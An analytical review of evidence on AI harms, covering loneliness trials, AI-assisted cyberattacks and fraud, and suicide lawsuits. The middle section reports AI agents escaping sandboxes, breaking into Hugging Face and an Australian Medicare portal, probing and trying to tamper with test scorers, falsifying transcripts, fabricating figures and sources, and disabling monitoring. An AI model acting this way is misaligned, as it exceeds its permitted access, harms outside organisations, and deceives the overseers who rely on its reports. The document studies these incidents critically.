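*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the largest early trial on loneliness. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, whereas Bastani's study compared using a chatbot with practising from books.

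The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also varied the subject, with some people discussing personal matters, some impersonal ones and the rest anything they liked, which made nine groups. At the start and end of the study, participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as using it more than they wanted to.

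| Question | Did random assignment test it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does voice affect people differently from text? | Yes | Somewhat less loneliness and dependence with voice, but the advantage shrank among heavy users |
| Do personal conversations affect people differently? | Yes | Slightly more loneliness but a tendency to less dependence, compared with open-ended conversations |
| Does heavy use make people lonelier? | No | Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent |
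| Does using a chatbot at all make people lonelier? | No | No group without a chatbot |

Most public discussion concerned heavy use, but the participants chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A person whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and used the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. Surveys that link AI companionship to loneliness, such as Gallup's in 2026, have the same weakness.

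On average, participants became slightly less lonely during the four weeks and socialised a little less. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the chatbot caused either change. People may sign up for a study at a bad time and feel better a month later anyway. The average participant used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, so the trial provides limited evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

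Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) included the missing group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They asked 183 people either to talk with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant difference between the two groups' social health or relationships. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but a large effect on most users is unlikely.

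In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that people felt less lonely straight after talking with an AI companion, about as much as after talking with another person and more than after watching videos. This relief may not last. It could also encourage people to return to the chatbot instead of finding company, an effect that a week-long study can hardly detect.

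Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying a cause of dependence in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*. In trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a model's internal activity to create versions that sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then randomly assigned participants to these versions. Over a month, participants enjoyed the conversations less, but their attachment and their desire for future AI companionship grew. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. The researchers found no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

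This experiment shows that a developer's choices can increase attachment, which the correlation between heavy use and loneliness in Fang's trial could not show. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and a month is too short to see whether it replaces friendships. But attachment grew while enjoyment declined, with no measurable benefit, and that is a good reason for developers not to make chatbots seek relationships by default.

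Trials of this size can easily miss rare, severe harms, such as the deaths and delusions that some families and doctors have connected with chatbots. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if none of 981 people suffers a serious crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 981, or 0.3 per cent. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that rate would mean more than 3.6 million people.

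## Records of deliberate misuse

Researchers can't ethically test blackmail or bank fraud on unsuspecting people, so most evidence about deliberate misuse comes from records that companies, police and regulators keep for their own purposes. These records can establish that a harm happened, which an experiment with a harmless substitute cannot, but they cover only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

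### Who does the counting

| Record | Covers | Misses | Who benefits from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' reports | Accounts a company caught and chose to describe | Undetected users, rivals' customers, users of open-weight models | The company, if its safeguards look effective |
| Police and security agencies | Suspects they caught and incidents they learned of | Crimes nobody reported | Agencies seeking money or powers |
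| Breach notifications | Organisations that found a breach and had to report it | Breaches nobody has noticed | Firms that sell protection |
| Complaints and surveys | People who know they are victims and will say so | People who are embarrassed or unaware | Campaigners for new laws |

AI companies have the most direct evidence of what a model contributed, because they can often read the conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It warns that these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable cases it found, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that outsiders can't verify such claims, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. But other organisations had found parts of the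 same activity. Microsoft had already described some of the Russian espionage in the report, and a group investigating the Wagner mercenaries had tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation.

Police can examine a suspect's computer, but their cases take time. In December 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack that January on a chain of internet cafes, in which he allegedly stole about 7.25 million pieces of personal information. They suspect he used ChatGPT to improve his program, according to The Japan News' *Teen in Japan Arrested Over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2025). He had taught himself programming since primary school and won a prize in a cybersecurity contest, so it is unclear how much help he needed.

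Breach notifications show when a company reported a breach, which may be years after it began. In September 2026 the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet announced that intruders might have seen the details of up to 1.36 million accounts. The intruders accessed the database repeatedly between April 2023 and March 2026, according to @IT's *タイムズ、デジタル庁、不正アクセス続出の“魔の9月”*.

### Familiar attacks at higher speed

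In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including government agencies, technology companies and chemical manufacturers. The company said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

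That percentage measures the share of the work, not the damage done. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the spies got into only a few of their targets, and that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The case is good evidence that an agent can carry out most of a real intrusion. It doesn't show that this group would have failed without one, since government spies were breaking into such organisations long before language models existed.

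By September 2026 Anthropic had found similar operations run by ordinary criminals and individuals. One person with a political motive broke into the systems of at least 14 organisations, stole records of party members and donors, and built a service that let anyone look up a movement's supporters by name. Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, the case shows how a model's breadth of skill makes misuse easier.

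None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's report depended on a technique new to defenders. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. An agent that works alone makes an attack cheaper and faster, but the harm depends mostly on whom the attacker hits and what they take. In a case that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated, an attacker using AI did in less than ten hours what would have taken people about two weeks, according to @IT.

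The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly reported in November 2026 that there had been a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some had disabled services or given intruders access to organisations' systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, but they were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the rise coincided with the appearance of free hacking agents that anyone can download. The NCSC had forecast in 2025 that most attackers would use or adapt commercial and open-weight models instead of building their own.

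The attacks are not novel, so ordinary security measures still work against them, but old methods can do much more damage when they become cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack used to cost a criminal £5,000 in labour and now costs £50. A small firm with £1,000 to steal is now worth attacking. Figures from Japan fit this pattern. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that data leaks from cyberattacks rose by 49 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and nearly doubled at firms with 300 or fewer employees.

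The NCSC's annual figures show no sign of a wave before September. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it handled 429 incidents and classed nearly half of them as nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, so the drop in nationally significant ones doesn't prove that serious attacks became rarer. Its head, Richard Horne, expects AI-assisted attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The past year's figures neither support nor refute his forecast.

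On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that American officials suspect Chinese-linked hackers of using Artex, a free AI agent, to enter several government systems. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the accusation. Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* reports figures from an earlier FBI notice about Artex. After a breach at one software supplier, attackers tried to log in to the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations, and an attack on a South Korean financial company exposed the data of about 67,000 people. The 2,250 figure is much less alarming than it looks, because it counts organisations where attackers tried to log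 in, whether or not they succeeded.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches between 1 and 16 October 2026, about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. It had received 303 in all of September, about 10 a day, according to Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص*. The breaches since April had exposed the records of some 260 million people, a total more than twice Japan's population because it counts people again each time another company loses their data.

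Some of the attacks also interrupted services. An attack on a cloud company cut off 495 business and municipal customers, and a frozen-food distributor had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. Dozens of municipalities temporarily lost their system for sending earthquake and typhoon warnings.

There can be far more reports than attacks, because a breach at one supplier can oblige dozens of its customers to report. ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！* (2026) lists 85 disclosures by listed companies and their subsidiaries in the first week of November. Fifty-six of them came from a breach at a single email service and five from a breach at another supplier. Even if each of the other 24 had a separate cause, only 26 attacks led to the 85 disclosures. If October's reports had a similar pattern, the number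 of attacks rose much less than fivefold.

It is even harder to say how many of the attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* attributes many to AI, but only tentatively. Mihoko Matsubara, who heads cybersecurity strategy at the telecoms company NTT, said in mid-October that nobody had confirmed the use of AI in the recent attacks, though it would not surprise her (ABC Color's *Una ola de ciberataques en Japón filtra millones de datos* (2026)). @IT examined three of the largest breaches that came to light in September, including Sakura Internet's, and found no sign of AI in what the victims had published.

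Victims can occasionally recognise an AI agent by its behaviour. DIVD, a Dutch nonprofit that reports software flaws, concluded that an agent had broken into its systems in September. The intruder had worked faster than any person could, left written notes of its steps and changed settings in ways that hindered its own attack, according to Toyo Keizai's *不正アクセス急増の裏にAI攻撃*. Few companies could identify an agent this way, and one that made no odd mistakes would be harder to recognise.

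The rise in Japan was sudden and affected many unrelated companies just as free hacking agents were spreading, as one would expect if AI were an important cause. South Korea's regulator also received 1,019 reports of leaks between January and October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025, according to Segye Ilbo's *2026년 ‘개인정보 유출 신고’ 1019건…2025년보다 2.3배 폭증* (2026), although some of these involved officials who had sent a document to the wrong person. AI probably contributed to the surge in Japan, but nobody has measured how much.

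### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Later that month many people feared a much larger wave. Security researchers using OpenAI's and Google's models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. In theory an attacker could have taken control of a web server remotely without a password, Boston 25 News reported. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

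SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October the confirmed attacks had succeeded only against decoys, servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass attacks on real sites. The fear of them was still reasonable, because the flaws were real and attackers with agents could have searched the internet for unprotected sites faster than the owners could install the fixes.

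The decoys showed that somebody had a working attack and was looking for victims. They did not show that AI had written the attack, or how many real sites were still unprotected. Perhaps the predicted wave of attacks never came because owners acted quickly, in which case the warning helped to prevent it. Attackers may also have found easier targets, or broken into sites without anyone noticing yet, since five days is little time to detect a careful intruder. These explanations have different implications for the next such flaw, and the lack of reported attacks doesn't show which are right.

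AI also helped the defenders here, because researchers used it to find the flaws so that PHP's developers could fix them. If criminals would otherwise have found the flaws first, AI may have reduced the overall risk, but nobody knows how long the flaws would have stayed hidden without it.

### Fraud

Official fraud statistics record how much money people lost, but usually not which tools the criminals used. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, a total that includes losses from fake investments and ransomware. To attribute any of these losses to AI, investigators would have to show in each case that the criminals used AI and that the fraud would have failed or earned less without it.

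Victims often can't tell whether AI was used. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time, so many victims of a cloned voice would not know they had heard one. Others may blame AI for a call that a human impersonator made. Many never report the crime out of embarrassment. Recordings, seized computers and AI companies' records are better evidence, but they exist for only a few cases.

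One of the clearest recorded cases is the theft of about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024. An employee in Hong Kong had suspected that a message was fraudulent, but made the transfers after joining a video call on which criminals had faked the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The fakes overcame the employee's doubts, which is good evidence that AI made a difference, although they were video and audio, not language model output.

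Language models are more useful to criminals whose schemes require a lot of writing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and then to do the work. Anthropic judged that some of them could not otherwise have written basic programs or professional English. The same report describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. In both cases, newcomers seem to have used AI to commit crimes they lacked the skill to commit without it.

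In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been impersonating senior American officials since 2023, using AI-generated voices and text messages to contact the officials' relatives and acquaintances. The criminals asked for money transfers, personal documents or introductions to other people, according to The National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). The alert is good evidence that such attempts are common enough to worry the FBI, but not of how often they succeed.

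### Propaganda that hardly anyone saw

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to change what people believe or do. The company rated their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Material in the lowest category stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

| Operation | Output | Reach |
|---|---|---|
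| French advertising agency working for clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Category 2, little engagement from real people |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Category 2, no sign of spread to real communities |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 false headlines and 300 stories | Category 3, similar videos on several platforms |
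| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | Category 4, broadcast on FM radio and carried by local news outlets |

Models have made propaganda nearly free to write, but getting people to read it is still hard, as the persuasion experiments suggested. The operation with the widest reach in the table had a radio station. Three others in the report worked for Iranian state bodies, and four accounts served Russian state media, which also already had audiences. One of the Russian posts that Anthropic could trace had about 2,000 views. In Malaysia, the operators' own software recorded millions of views, but that software was designed to generate artificial views.

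These results probably understate what such operations could achieve. Anthropic often sees them while people are still building them, and it shut some down before they could find an audience. It may also have missed the more careful ones. However, the Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind, and listeners in the Central African Republic may not have believed what they heard.

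### Sexual images made without consent

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people this abuse affects. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent, or about 350 people, said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. The survey can't count victims who don't know about the images, and some respondents may have been unwilling to answer truthfully. In Britain, 15 per cent of adults say they have seen pornographic deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. That figure measures exposure rather than the number of victims, since millions of people can see images of the same few victims.

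Women and girls are the main targets of fake nudes, and schools have reported pupils who made them of their classmates. A girl whose classmates pass around such a picture of her can suffer even if they all know it is fake, so labels and detection software would not protect her. The number of incidents in public databases has risen sharply since 2021, but this partly reflects how much attention journalists pay to the subject.

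Image generators do most of this damage, and text models do little. The distinction is less clear to users because a chatbot can pass a request to an image generator. Around the start of 2026, users of X had its chatbot, Grok, undress real women in photographs. All such images should be included in a count of harms from "AI", but only those made through a chatbot should be counted as harms from language models.

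The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated sexual images of children began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It is too early to measure any effect. The ban can pressure companies that offer such apps, but it can't remove open-weight image models from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

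### What a blocked request proves

The most widely reported part of Anthropic's September report concerned biology. In May 2026 an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, more harmful. The request raised suspicion partly because a military institute was to do the work and the request came through a service that concealed its users' location. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* put the possible link to biological weapons in its headline. But the same research could help scientists develop vaccines. Anthropic says the people in its five biological cases are working scientists, and it does not assert that they intended harm.

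A blocked request proves that somebody asked for something and that a filter recognised it, but not that the person wanted a weapon, could have made one, or failed to get the answer elsewhere. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya request, but the operator of the service was back within days and later sent other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse, and the research continued. To show that the filter prevented harm, one would need to know what the scientists did next and how much worse their work was without Claude.

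In the other cases, misuse is hard to tell from science. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models because filters on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic thinks the models gave little more than clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox. No filter blocked it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

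John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" in such cases without democratic oversight. Outsiders also can't check whether a filter blocked mainly dangerous or harmless requests, since they see only the examples the company publishes.

Evidence of what people did outside the conversation is more informative. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, although the filters blocked many of its requests. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

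## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

The people in those records used AI for something they wanted done, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Before these incidents, which had real victims, the case that people could lose control of AI rested mainly on theoretical arguments and experiments in invented settings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

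In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. For the test, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to see what the models could do without them.

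The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

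Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents had attacked it, reported no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and call in outside investigators. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model instead. The known damage was stolen data and an expensive clean-up, but it could have been much worse if the agents had altered files that other companies download and run.

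Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

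OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that this was not the main reason, since within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. The agents had inferred from a published paper about the test that the scoring program would also check how they got each flag and reject any they had obtained by cheating. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

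Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and took no part. Another wrote that it should not take part, but did so when another agent told it to. The models could evidently identify the attack as outside their task, but this did not reliably stop them.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Platformer quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they said they had disclosed any important removals. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The account of motives is less certain because it depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully explain what they did.

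OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as its own reports show:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who dealt with later alerts did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
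| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, a day later, linked them to Hugging Face |

By 19 July Hugging Face had found the intruders, removed them and announced the break-in. OpenAI had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on this test. OpenAI says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

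### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. On the Medicare site, it read parts of internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

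Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By comparison, a 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank compromised data on about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the Medicare case is in one respect more worrying than the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agent hacked without being told to. OpenAI had asked it to look up some figures, while the agents in the July break-in were taking a hacking test.

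OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, so the government might never have learned of it without the email.

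### The 19 published cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

Six cases that OpenAI published in September were mostly less serious. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that was supposed to find some earnings figures. It used access keys that other people had accidentally exposed online, still couldn't get the figures, and made them up. Another model had calculated an answer about the sizes of lakes, and when the user asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This did little damage, but a user who followed the citation would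 have been checking the model's answer against a file the model had made.

OpenAI warned that these cases don't show how often its models misbehave. They also don't include every incident it knew about. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident because it resembled cases the company had already shared, and outside researchers published it. In November, California's attorney general said that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. If OpenAI's published cases and the reported losses of control are defined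 similarly, the company had published fewer than a quarter of its known cases by mid-October.

OpenAI says it reviewed billions of training and test runs, so eighty cases would be fewer than one in every ten million runs. This rate is only a rough guide to how common the problem is, because the break-in at Hugging Face counts as one case but involved hundreds of agents, and a review can miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

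ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped a sandbox, and that both companies largely blamed operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources and leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It relies mostly on public reports, so METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

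### Negligence and the word "rogue"

OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames poor management at the company and dismisses stories of AI run amok as science fiction. His lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

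Melanie Mitchell also blames the people who ran the test and objects to talk of rogue agents that escape from cages, scheme and collude. In a passage that the Los Angeles Times columnist quotes, she places this talk in a long tradition of misleading human metaphors for AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went furthest with such language, describing the message boards as three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell in turn. Furze reports in *Rogue AI* that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called this "dangerously misleading". Olson (2026) argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that such descriptions distract people from OpenAI's failures.

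Mitchell and Olson are right that some words shift the blame. "Rogue" suggests an employee who defied the company, but OpenAI chose the tasks, tools and safeguards. "Civilisation" implies a way of life, and the records contain no evidence of one. Even the METR investigators wrote that agents expressed "great excitement" on finding the message board, because one agent had written "OH MY GOD!" Models learn such phrases from human writing, so they are poor evidence of feeling.

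Their objection is weaker against words that summarise behaviour. People say that a chess program wants to capture the queen because this predicts its next moves, not because they think it has desires. Saying that the agents "coordinated" means that messages from some changed what others did, which the transcripts show. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without malicious goals. Agents can be worth worrying about even if they have no agency, contrary to an argument that Platformer encountered. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines whether or not anything had intended to attack them.

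Human negligence and a system's dangerous behaviour can both cause the same accident. If a zookeeper leaves a gate open and a tiger mauls a visitor, the keeper is to blame, but the visitor was also hurt because tigers are dangerous. Bonta's argument even depends on the system being dangerous, because OpenAI could have foreseen the attack only if such models tend to behave this way when safeguards are missing.

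The best evidence for negligence comes from OpenAI. When it later ran its models on the same test with the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT, the rate at which they compromised other systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. Better precautions would probably have prevented most of the damage. But a large reduction can still leave some attacks when a company runs very many agents. If, to use invented figures, 5 per cent of 20,000 agents attacked other systems without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attacking agents from 1,000 to ten.

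### How close the agents came to loss of control

The incidents are demonstrated harms, because Hugging Face and the Australian government both confirmed that agents had entered their systems without permission. They are also cases of lost control in the everyday sense that Bonta uses. They are not cases of lost control in the stricter sense, which requires that there be no clear way to regain it, because the models ran on OpenAI's computers and the company stopped the tests and locked the main model away.

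This supports Philip Ball's point that staff could have switched the system off. But when staff investigated an alert on 27 June, they traced it to the test and let the test continue because they did not think they needed to switch the system off. A more capable system would not have to disable the off switch if its behaviour looked harmless enough.

There is also no good evidence that the agents intended to hurt anyone, though the theoretical argument for loss of control does not require malice. The reasons they recorded were mostly about their scores, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the METR investigation, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, they did try to falsify their own transcripts to fool the automatic scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of falsification. People use the same transcripts to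 investigate incidents, so better falsification could mislead them too, even if that was not its purpose.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went much further in a personal essay, quoted by Platformer, in which she wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". There is no established way to measure such progress, and the agents had not shown that they could do some of the hardest parts of a takeover, such as staying hidden once people were looking for them or surviving after OpenAI shut them down. Her more useful claim is that another comparable jump in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A smaller sign of this came in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring,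 according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The incidents don't refute this, since nobody lost control permanently, but the judgement was about the models of that winter. By July, agents were working together for days, getting around controls and entering other companies' systems. A lasting escape would probably require all three. In August, OpenAI wrote that the capabilities of current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards.

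## Deaths, delusions and costly errors

Dozens of people have sued OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and violence that they blame on ChatGPT. Most evidence of such harms consists of case reports, which are detailed accounts of what happened to one person or a few. A case report can establish that something happened, and sometimes how, but not how often it happens or whether it would have happened without the chatbot.

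Whether a few cases are enough to show that something causes harm depends on how common the harm is without it. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to The Lancet that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe abnormalities, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5 per cent. Coincidence was unlikely to explain such a large difference, and he was right. In 1998 the same journal published a report on 12 children, eight of whom had reportedly developed behavioural problems after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. But signs of autism often appear at around the age when children get that vaccine, so some parents were bound to notice them soon after vaccination. Large studies found no link, and The Lancet retracted the report. Suicide and psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, are also common enough that many chatbot users would be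 affected even if chatbots played no part.

### Lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations with technology it used to stop requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

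OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that Adam had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. Both sides could be quoting the conversations accurately, since a chatbot that repeatedly recommends help can still write something harmful at other times.

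On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. This admission makes the mechanism the Raines describe more plausible, but it isn't evidence of what happened in Adam's conversations.

The transcripts in these cases let a court read what the chatbot wrote and when, whereas after most suicides nobody has a full record of what friends or websites told the person. They can't show what Adam would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. To find causation, a California jury would generally need to find only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not that it was the only cause. A verdict would be a finding about one boy, based on evidence both sides had tested, and would not show how often chatbots contribute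 to suicides.

Other families have made similar claims. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier filed *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) over the death of Alice Carrier. The court order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) concerns a request to handle the Raines' suit together with several others in California. Grouping cases saves the courts work and doesn't imply that the claims are true. In January 2026 the companion chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, so no jury will decide what caused those deaths.

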